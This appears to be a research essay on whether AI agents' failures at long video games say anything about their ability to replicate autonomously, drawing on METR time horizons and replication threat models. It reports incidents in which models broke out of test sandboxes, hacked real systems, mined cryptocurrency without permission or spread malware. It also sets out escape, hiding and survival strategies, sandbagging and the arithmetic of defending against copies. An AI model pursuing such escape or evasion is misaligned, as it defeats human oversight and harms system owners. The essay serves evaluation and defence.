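In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Anthropic searched its own records in response.

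Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models, all during security tests by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models therefore had reason to believe that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise, so these cases are better evidence that agents can get into real systems than that they want to escape.

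The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about Anthropic's own tests and internal systems, but the scan can't cover open models that other people run on their own machines, because Anthropic has no records of those runs.

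Other cases involve different steps in METR's chain. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, developed by researchers linked to Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, a way to turn computing power into money. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes three Claude agents that received conflicting instructions about the same software and attacked one another with malware that copied itself but did not copy Claude.

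None of these agents needed to want to survive. The podcaster Wiblin, discussing METR's 2026 report on rogue agents inside AI companies, suggests that agents seize extra computing power because training rewards models for solving the immediate problem by any means they can find. An agent could copy itself for the same reason, if more copies would help it finish a task.

No incident on public record by December 2026 appears to include all the steps of autonomous replication, in which an agent escapes, funds itself, multiplies and resists removal. The known cases are mostly break-ins, and the tests suggest that breaking in is no longer the hardest step.

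### Replication in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model has them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each at some point ranked replication without human help among the most serious risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reduced its role in their frameworks, as Air and colleagues recount.

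Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. Version 2.0, in October 2024, changed it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3, and version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly moved replication from the abilities OpenAI tracks to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

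The timing looks odd because success in direct tests rose sharply over the same period. METR ranked a dedicated test lower because replication alone does little damage and what the copies can do depends on more general abilities. That is a partial defence, since a framework can cover those abilities separately. A threshold based on easy tests might also require costly safeguards for models that could not keep running for a day against real defenders.

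But besides helping to estimate damage, a threshold requires a company to decide in advance what it will do when a model passes, which matters because replication is unusually hard to reverse. These frameworks also don't cover the models that did the copying. Every working copy in Palisade's study ran on a Qwen model, which Alibaba had already released for anyone to download.

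## How long game failures lasted, and what that says about forecasts

The third premise of the argument from games is that agents' weaknesses will last for years. By December 2026, agents had beaten enough games to test this. The table shows how many months passed between a documented failure by a language-model agent and the first success by any such agent. *Pokémon* has two rows because Gemini finished a year before Claude.

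| Game | Documented failure | Success | Months | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon Red* or *Blue*, any agent | February 2025 | May 2025 | 3 | different model, more helpful harness |
| *Pokémon Red*, Claude's stream | February 2025 | May 2026 | 15 | several new models, some new tools, fewer hints |
| *NetHack* | November 2024 | September 2026 | 22 | new model, memory in files, access to the source code |
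| *Minecraft*, killing the dragon | September 2026 | September 2026 | under 1 | different model and interface |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | 6 | new model, preserved reasoning |
| *Slay the Spire*, base difficulty | about April 2026 | by October 2026 | about 6 | new models |
| *Slay the Spire 2*, lowest difficulty | March to July 2026 | by July 2026 | at most 4 | different harness |

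Each of these failures lasted less than two years. Someone who watched Claude wander around Mt. Moon in March 2025 and expected agents to keep failing at long games until 2030 would have been wrong about all of them.

The starting dates are less certain than the finishing dates. The 22 months for *NetHack* are counted from the tests in which the best model averaged 1.5% progress. But models were still struggling in January 2026, when Kenny wondered in a blog post whether he or a language model would win first. Counting from that post gives eight months. The starting date for *Minecraft* is even less certain, because an agent called Voyager was already playing it in 2023. Counting from then gives 40 months, but Voyager's task was to explore and learn skills, not to kill the dragon.

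### Two games called Slay the Spire

In *Slay the Spire*, a single player climbs a tower, choosing a route and fighting battles with a deck of cards that grows along the way. Losing a battle ends the run, so a poor early card choice can cause a loss an hour later.

Two reports from 2026 give win rates for different games in the *Slay the Spire* series. In July, *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cited a public benchmark in which five set-ups of leading models won no games of *Slay the Spire 2*, a sequel released that March, at the lowest difficulty. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the original game at base difficulty. These results therefore don't show that win rates jumped from zero to 98% in three months.

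The zero also doesn't show that models of the time were unable to win the sequel. Cheng and colleagues built their own harness, which described the game in text and wrote a fresh prompt for each decision instead of passing along the whole history. With no stored experience, their agent won 3 out of 10 games at the same difficulty. It won 6 out of 10 when they added a library of short strategy guides, which the harness supplied whenever the situation matched. With so few games, that difference could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.37), and adding summaries of earlier runs to the guides made no difference. The developer reports that even people win only 16% of their games at the lowest difficulty.

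The October figures come from SpireClimb, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which the model has to click on the screen as a person would. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, says that leading models could barely beat the original game months earlier. This is probably the cleanest comparison in the table of intervals because the same benchmark covers both the older and newer models.

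SpireClimb also shows how much success depends on difficulty. At the original game's hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and Astra won 17%, while the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85%. At the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier, Astra won 35% and top players win about 95%. Epoch AI included the sequel because models have much less knowledge of it, and the reasonable scores there suggest Astra wasn't relying only on old strategy guides.

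Caution may explain some of the losses at high difficulty. A Japanese news report, *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究* (Fujiwara, 2026), describes a study in which recent models struggled late in *Slay the Spire* and died because they put safety first. A player who avoids every risk early in a run may reach the last battles with a deck too weak to win them. Something similar happened to the *NetHack* bots that stayed on the upper levels and starved.

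### Why the table makes failures look short

A list of beaten games leaves out every game that agents haven't beaten yet. Suppose five games will take them 3, 6, 8, 15 and 40 months. After 20 months, a researcher would see only the four beaten games, which took an average of 8 months, although the average for all five is 14.4. Failure times for a new benchmark also look too short because they are measured only from its release. Models would have failed at ARC-AGI-3 for years before March 2026 if it had existed.

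People also report wins more readily than losses, and the table sets a low bar by counting a single win as a success.

Changes to the harness distort the intervals only if they wouldn't help with other tasks. Memory files are useful for almost any long job, so it makes sense to count the improvement from them as progress. The 37 *Minecraft* tools that helped Claude Opus 5 kill the dragon are useful only in *Minecraft*, so they can distort the intervals.

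Training on the game itself could distort the record much more. Amber Eye, a program by the developer 8e9f, began with almost no knowledge of *Slay the Spire* and played about 13.8 million games over a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 games with one character at the highest difficulty, according to 8e9f's *Amber Eye*. That is about as good as the best human players and far better than any language model on SpireClimb. But Amber Eye can't do anything else, so its score is not evidence of ability at other tasks, such as running a server.

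*AlphaDefect* (2026) describes a similar project for the sequel. Its networks trained on 14.2 billion decisions, and one of them won 117 of 151 runs of the released game. For most characters, half the training programs practised single fights, usually from positions saved during earlier runs, as Go-Explore returned to saved places. Removing this practice late in one character's training barely changed its win rate. The practice may have mattered more early in training, but the researchers didn't test that.

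If a company trained a language model on a popular game in this way, the model could go from beginner to expert without getting better at anything else. Outsiders usually can't check whether a company has done this. Testing on a sequel or an obscure game helps somewhat, but only until developers train on that game too.

Game failures can appear to last longer than they did. A full run of a long game is expensive, so months may pass between an agent becoming able to win and anyone paying for the attempt.

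### Games that still defeat the best agents

Apart from *Slay the Spire* at its hardest, the clearest recent defeat is in *StarCraft: Brood War*, a war game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model one hour to write a program that plays the game. Astra's programs did best, but won only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs written by people. An hour is very little time for this task, so the result mainly shows how much a model can do quickly. The number of practice games a model played against strong opponents during the hour was the strongest predictor of its score, which suggests that some models lost partly because they didn't test their programs enough.

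*Minecraft* through ordinary computer controls is another open case, since Astra failed that way and the later winners used special tools or wrote programs.

Models have only recently become better at learning from repeated play. Epoch AI tests this by having a model play *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness, several times while keeping notes. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* says the game was chosen because it is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision matters little. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. This weakness therefore lasted longer than the inability to finish *Pokémon Red*, which a model can finish without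 getting better at the game.

Most of these defeats seem different from Claude's problems in 2025. The agents usually keep track of their location and goal, but they play worse than experts or have had too little practice. The main exception is the days Astra spent on potatoes.

### How METR measures time horizons

Games are a patchwork of different rules and harnesses, so forecasters more often use METR's time horizons, which put many models on one scale. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the curve is

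P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can keep working by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that when agents succeed at a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. The people METR hires also know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who wrote the code.

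The horizon shrinks a great deal when a job requires high reliability. Rearranging the formula gives the longest task a model completes with probability *p*:

*t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*b*).

In a 2025 example from Epoch AI, the best model at the time had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes, which corresponds to *b* = 1. On the same curve, its 99% horizon is about 36 seconds. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Under the formula, its 99% horizon would be roughly half a minute.

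METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. But METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

A 50% success rate can also combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

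### The latest values

Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called that forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

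The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. On 20 November, it published new results with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

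These figures are consistent. An increase from one hour in February 2025 to about 40 hours in September 2026 is 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months, which would have given less than seven hours by September. If Astra's curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, its 40 hours fall to about seven hours at 80% reliability and less than nine minutes at 99%.

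Wyeth's April 2025 forecast relied on models reaching a horizon of one month of work between late 2028 and early 2031. A working month is about 167 hours, or two doublings from 40. At the recent, faster rate, a model would reach that horizon in the first half of 2027.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people who gave up or failed would raise them by 28% to 47%.

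The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have required less improvement than it seemed to.

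### Did games and time horizons improve together?

Four models have both a time horizon and a well-documented record in games.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Results in games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour | three badges in *Pokémon Red* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | eight badges, then stuck in Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | reached Victory Road much faster, also stuck; 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 |
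| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | won *NetHack*; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3; stalled in *Minecraft* |

Horizons and game results rose together across the four models. This is weak evidence that they depend on the same abilities, because almost every measure of AI rose between 2025 and 2026.

A time horizon is a poor guide to which game a model can finish. Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, when the longest measured horizons were under two hours. Bradshaw's average for a person playing *Pokémon Red*, its sister game, was 26 hours. Gemini could finish a game so much longer than its horizon because it had a helpful harness and could recover from almost any mistake. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours but failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3's short, unfamiliar games, in a harness that discarded much of a model's reasoning.

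Horizons also vary greatly between subjects. Epoch AI cites Tamay Besiroglu's observation that a similar analysis based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, even though they could not do a day's office work. A horizon measured on software tasks deserves more weight in forecasts of replication, since much of replication involves installing programs and fixing servers. However, METR's tasks have clear instructions and no opponent trying to stop the agent.

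### A forecast that depends on Montezuma's Revenge

Forecasters were using games to define general AI long before Claude's stream. A Metaculus question that opened in January 2020 asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI, a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal
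- score at least 90% on a hard test of working out what pronouns refer to
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues' agent found 15 rooms in 50 million frames, and the agents that later found nearly all the rooms practised for much longer. The condition therefore tested whether a system could learn quickly, and the reinforcement learners of 2020 could not. A language model's prior knowledge gives it a large advantage here.

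In 2022 the median forecast fell from around 2040 to before 2030 as language models improved rapidly. None of those models had explored the 24 rooms, so forecasters were probably assuming that general progress would carry over to the game. The wins of 2026 make that assumption look sensible, but they don't settle the question, which names a specific game and requires one system to meet all four conditions. The game is probably no longer the hardest of the four. The Loebner Prize last took place in 2019, so people may disagree about what counts as passing its test.

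### Short and long forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the contributors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The contributors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the member with the shortest timelines had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

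The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then extended several trends in research skill and automation, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

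None of these methods uses a game. The group didn't rely on games earlier either, when it called METR's time horizons the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The new forecast's weakness is instead that so much of it depends on one estimate about one company. METR itself would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

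Other forecasters gave much later dates that spring. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026.

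Timing explains some of the difference, because the panel answered before GPT-6 Astra's wins and about half a year before METR's estimate. The wording explains less, because its two main conditions have opposite effects. Including "every" occupation means a single exception delays the date, but beating a 90th-percentile professional is easier than beating the top experts, as the AI Futures Project's version requires. The poll asked about occupations, not games, and we can't tell from its medians whether any forecaster had Claude's stream in mind.

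The disagreement is probably more about how far success at checkable tasks will carry over to work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tested some of this work for its November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt each and no help. Mantell and Stewart say that the leading models did best on coding and data analysis and fell short when they had to design experiments or interpret results, and that no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards.

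Games are checkable tasks because earning a badge or killing a dragon clearly shows that the agent succeeded. The rapid wins of 2026 are therefore strong evidence against the claim that agents would stay stuck in long games for years, but they don't help much in predicting whether AI that can replace experts in every kind of office work will arrive in 2027 or 2050.

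## What threat models of replication should take from games

An AI system would not have to replace experts in every kind of office work to survive outside human control. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) lists four things it would need to do: work without supervision, earn money and pay its own costs, move or restart itself when it loses a machine, and adapt as conditions change. Long games test whether an agent can work without supervision and partly test whether it can adapt. But none of the agents that finished a game in 2025 or 2026 had to pay for its own computing or survive attempts to delete it.

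The second premise of the argument from games was that survival requires the same exploration and memory as a long game. This is true of only some parts of replication.

### How replication differs from a game

The table shows where replication is harder or easier than a typical long game, and therefore where game results make replication look too easy or too hard.

| Condition | Long games | Replication | Effect |
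|---|---|---|---|
| Free retries | usual, except in *NetHack* | free for a failed installation, costly once a defender notices | understate |
| Clear feedback | badges, levels, a dead dragon | a new copy answers or doesn't, but nothing shows whether anyone has noticed it | overstate for copying, understate for hiding |
| Prior knowledge | walkthroughs for famous games, none for ARC-AGI-3 | manuals for servers and software, none for surviving a year | unfamiliar games overstate for copying, famous ones understate for survival |
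| Code or pixels | often pixels | mostly commands and code | overstate |
| Active opponents | programmed enemies that players can beat | people who change their defences | understate |
| Irreversible mistakes | rare outside *NetHack* | closed accounts, alarms, lost passwords | understate |
| Money and time limits | someone else pays, and many games wait | bills fall due, and owners fix security flaws | understate |

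An agent can get quicker feedback on copying itself than on staying hidden. It can test a new copy by sending it a question, but it may not learn that somebody has noticed it until it loses the machine. Hiding therefore has a sparse reward, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, except that the first signal may also end the run.

Opponents matter because they can make an agent's knowledge out of date. The Ender Dragon killed the Gemini agents 69 times, but it followed the same rules throughout, so whatever the agents learned from one death was still true in the next fight. Claude had trouble with false notes even in a cave that never changed, and a security team can make accurate notes false by changing the passwords and repairing the flaw after the first break-in.

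The cost of running an agent is easy to overlook in games because the agent doesn't pay it. In the screenshot-only test of *Pokémon FireRed*, Claude Fable 5 used 1,785 turns for $65.40, or about 3.7 cents a turn. At that price, the 112,000 steps that Opus 4.5 spent in the Cinnabar Mansion would cost around $4,100. An agent stuck for that long on rented servers would have to earn that money while it was still stuck. On stolen machines it would pay no rent, but every extra day would give the owners another chance to find it.

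Game results tend to overstate how hard it is for a model to copy itself and understate how hard it is to keep the copy running. A model that gets lost in Pokémon's Mt. Moon may be closer to copying itself than its game record suggests, while one that finishes the game may still be far from able to keep a copy running for a year.

### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error it doesn't repair ends the attempt. If it repairs none, its chance of completing 500 steps is

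0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand is fatal, and the chance rises to

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

In general, for an error rate *q*, a share *r* of errors repaired and *n* steps, the chance of success is

*P* = (1 − *q*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

With *q* fixed at 1%, the length of the job makes an enormous difference:

| Steps | No errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
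|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 5,000 | practically zero | 0.7% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors will almost certainly complete a 50-step escape but will almost certainly fail to survive for 5,000 steps. To complete 500 steps 90% of the time, it would have to repair about 98% of its errors.

The most useful part of a game record for a threat model is how the agent behaves after a mistake. Opus 4.5 repaired one mistake by returning to the Safari Zone for the Gold Teeth, but its false notes about the Cinnabar Mansion made its errors harder to repair. Both look like slow progress in a step count, but only the false notes suggest that an agent would fail on its own.

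The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, but a real job can mix steps that an agent always completes with steps that it always fails. If an agent can't pass or get around an identity check, its accuracy on the other 499 steps doesn't matter.

### Right once and right every time

The best models of late 2026 still occasionally get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that have different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

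The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most lenient score and the strictest ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The same five models therefore look flawless if they can retry and unreliable if they can't. Both scores matter for replication, but at different steps. An agent can make many attempts to install software on a machine it already controls, so the lenient score is the better guide for that step. It may get only one attempt to break into a monitored network, so the strict score is more relevant there.

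The exam doesn't supply an error rate for the formula above, though. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the questions are harder for models than everyday ones. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam also consists of single questions, so a model can't act, see that something went wrong and fix it. Putting 97% into the formula gives an agent about a one-in-four-million chance of completing 500 steps, but GPT-6 Astra survived 37,140 turns of *NetHack* on one life.

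Part of the fall to 85.8% also comes from multiplying probabilities, since four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being right would all be right only 89% of the time. The exam still shows that a model with a high average can be some way short of the consistency it needs when it has only one attempt.

### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred chances

An AI system that can copy itself could make up for a low success rate by trying many times at once. If each of 100 copies has a 0.66% chance of completing the 500 steps, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

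1 − (1 − 0.0066)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 48%.

However, copies of one model are not independent. They have the same weights, so they tend to make the same false assumptions and overlook the same things. Opus 4.5 ignored two sliding tiles in the Team Rocket Hideout because its goal lay in the other direction. A hundred copies would all have had the same reason to ignore them. Copies may also share instructions, notes, software and a provider account.

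Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can get past a given obstacle at all, and that if it can, each copy has a 6.6% chance of succeeding. The average chance per copy is still 0.66%. But there is a 90% chance that the obstacle stops all 100 copies, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%, instead of the 48% it would be if the copies succeeded or failed independently.

Using several different models might help less than it seems. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published experiments about human thinking, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. It attributes this to difficulty depending mostly on the task rather than the model. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found little overlap between the questions that six models answered correctly, but this is weak evidence that their failures are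 independent. GPT-5.5 answered only 9 of the 85 questions correctly and Fable 5 only 3, so little overlap between them would be expected by chance alone. The *CogGym* result is more informative because the models succeeded often enough to compare, but neither test involves replication.

Copies also give each other away. Suppose they try one after another, and each attempt has a 0.66% chance of success and a 5% chance of setting off a response that stops all the rest. However many copies there are, the chance of a success before the alarm is at most

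0.0066 / (0.0066 + 0.05) ≈ 12%.

Shared weaknesses can also help the agents, because a solution that one copy finds will probably work for the others. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, for example, small models' success rate rose when they left notes for later copies. A defender should therefore worry more about how varied the copies' attempts are, and whether they can pass on what they learn, than about how many copies there are.

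### When copies multiply

A lasting population needs each copy to found more than one working successor, on average, before somebody shuts it down. If a copy founds *b* successors a day and defenders remove a share *d* of the copies each day, the average number of successors is

*R* = *b*/*d*.

Suppose a copy founds one successor every two days and lasts three days on average. Then *R* = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the population doubles about every four days. If defenders find copies twice as fast, *R* falls to 0.75, and a line dies out after four copies on average, including the founder. For any *R* below one, the average total is 1/(1 − *R*).

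An *R* above one doesn't guarantee growth either, because a new line can die out through bad luck. In the simplest version of this model, where the daily chances stay constant, a line with one founder dies out with probability 1/*R*, or about 67% at *R* = 1.5. With ten independent founders, the chance that every line dies out is about 2%, so it's much easier to stop replication at the first copy than at the tenth.

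Because the copies are similar, a software update or a blocked account that removes one may remove all of them in a day, whatever *R* was the day before. *R* can also fall along a chain of copies, as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate did in the tests by Air and colleagues. The targets had different flaws, so the drop doesn't show that the copies were worse than the original. But a population that starts with the easiest machines will run out of them, and *R* can then fall even if the copies are as capable as the original.

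Games have no equivalent of *R*. One agent finishing *Pokémon Red* once gives no information about how quickly an agent could set up successors or how quickly people would remove them.

### Three readings of a game failure

Some people take game failures as evidence of a lasting gap in autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February, gives this view good support. It concluded that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible and noted that agents had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings. Agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Viewers saw the same faults on Claude's stream, but they are hard to blame on the games because they also appeared in software work. *Humanity's First Exam* adds that even the best models have trouble being right every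 time.

The gap was real, but the evidence that it will last is poor. According to the same assessment, time horizons were growing rapidly, and they have since grown even faster. All the game failures with a known end lasted less than two years. Horizons at 80% reliability have also kept pace with those at 50%, so consistency has been improving along with ability. For the gap to last, some part of autonomy would have to stop improving while the rest continued, and no published trend yet shows that.

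Other people blame the failures on poor vision and weak harnesses, neither of which need limit an agent that works in code. *An Exam for Active Observers* supports the vision explanation. People averaged 96.1% on its visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% but is a very strong programmer, so anyone judging it by its visual score would badly underestimate what it could do at a command line. The harness explanation is also well supported, since preserving Astra's reasoning raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by at least 36 points. An escaped agent could bring good memory software with it, or write its own as Astra did for *NetHack*.

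But some of the failures happened in text. For example, GPT-4o ate rotten food, GPT-4.1 returned to familiar areas in *Deephome*, and Guan and colleagues describe small models losing passwords. Vision isn't always decisive even in games, since Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots the same summer it failed the visual exam. This reading is a good reason to discount any one failure until someone has tried a better harness, but it can't explain all of them.

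The remaining view is that game failures matter for long survival but not for a brief escape. The arithmetic above supports this view, because an agent with a fixed rate of unrepaired errors can manage a short job and still fail at a long one. The record supports it too. One of Air and colleagues' agents spread through three rented machines in under three hours, but no agent is known to have kept itself running for months against opposition. Live Science cites researchers who argued in September 2025 that the ability to copy itself isn't enough to make an agent dangerous, and that its autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools and networks matter much more.

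This view fits the evidence best, but a brief escape could still do harm. An agent could do serious damage in an afternoon, or leave behind copies that need little attention, for instance on television boxes whose owners never check them. Long survival no longer tests the agent's own abilities if someone else does the upkeep. A criminal could pay the bills and restart the copies, and if an agent hid on its own developer's computers, the developer would pay for the electricity. Before using any game result, a threat model should therefore state how long the agent has to last and who keeps it running.

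### Which failures are evidence of safety

A failure in a game is good evidence of safety if the agent lacked an ability that a step in the threat model requires and had no other way to complete that step. Trouble recognising a Pokémon Center isn't good evidence of safety for an agent that will rent servers through a text interface. Repeating a refuted idea for days would be good evidence if the threat model requires months of unsupervised work, provided that the agent still repeated refuted ideas when it had good notes and a different task.

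Evaluators also need to know whether the model was trying. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, a table of steps that a rogue agent might take, covers the possibility that a model deliberately does badly on a test to appear less dangerous. Researchers have shown that models can do this when prompted or trained to, but there is limited evidence that they do it spontaneously outside controlled settings. When a model refuses a task, evaluators also can't tell whether it could have done it.

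A model that scores zero on a replication test may still be able to succeed occasionally. GPT-5.1 produced no working copy in the 85 runs it didn't refuse. But a model with a 3.5% success rate would have about a 5% chance of failing 85 times in a row, so the data can't exclude a rate that high. Such a model would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. To rule out a success rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 3,000 straight failures.

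Recording how far each run got takes far fewer resources. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones, from finding the target's web application to getting an answer from the new copy. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, but it gained full control of the target in 36% of them. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the same number of parameters, gained control in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 13%. The older model's milestone results were therefore some warning that a later model might succeed.

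A single average over all the steps would hide this. Suppose one model always completes nine steps out of ten and always fails the tenth, while another completes each step 90% of the time. Both average 90%, but the first never finishes and the second finishes about 35% of its runs (0.9¹⁰). Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) found a real example in *MemRiskBench*. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, scored 0.775 overall on tests of an agent's memory, but it passed only 1 of the 24 tests of whether it kept information where it belonged, such as not revealing one user's details to another.

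Running fewer tests to save money can make high-risk models harder to identify. When Jiang and colleagues kept a fifth of their tests, chosen at random within each type of risk, they identified only about a third of the models they had marked as high-risk using the full set. They tested only five models, with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the exact share may not carry over to leading models, but the problem will, because a small sample easily misses rare events.

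### How strong a harness to use and when to test again

Evaluators should test with the best harness the agent could realistically have. At present, that means preserved reasoning where the model supports it, organised memory files, helper programs and a second agent to take over when the first one's context window fills. The agent should also have time to improve its own software. If a model fails in a harness that deletes its thoughts after every action, the failure mainly shows that the harness is bad, and anyone who wants to misuse the model can replace the harness.

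A replication test should exclude aids that an agent on the internet would lack. Two examples from games are Mineflayer, which showed the Gemini agents what lay behind solid rock, and Antithesis's search, which could undo a death in *NetHack*. Running the test with and without each aid would show which ones the result depends on.

The agent also needs freedom to solve the problem in a way the evaluator didn't plan. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent was supposed to copy the model's weights from its own machine, but it worked out, without any suggestion, that they were publicly available and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead. Opus 4.6 did this most often. A test that counted only the planned route would have recorded those runs as failures.

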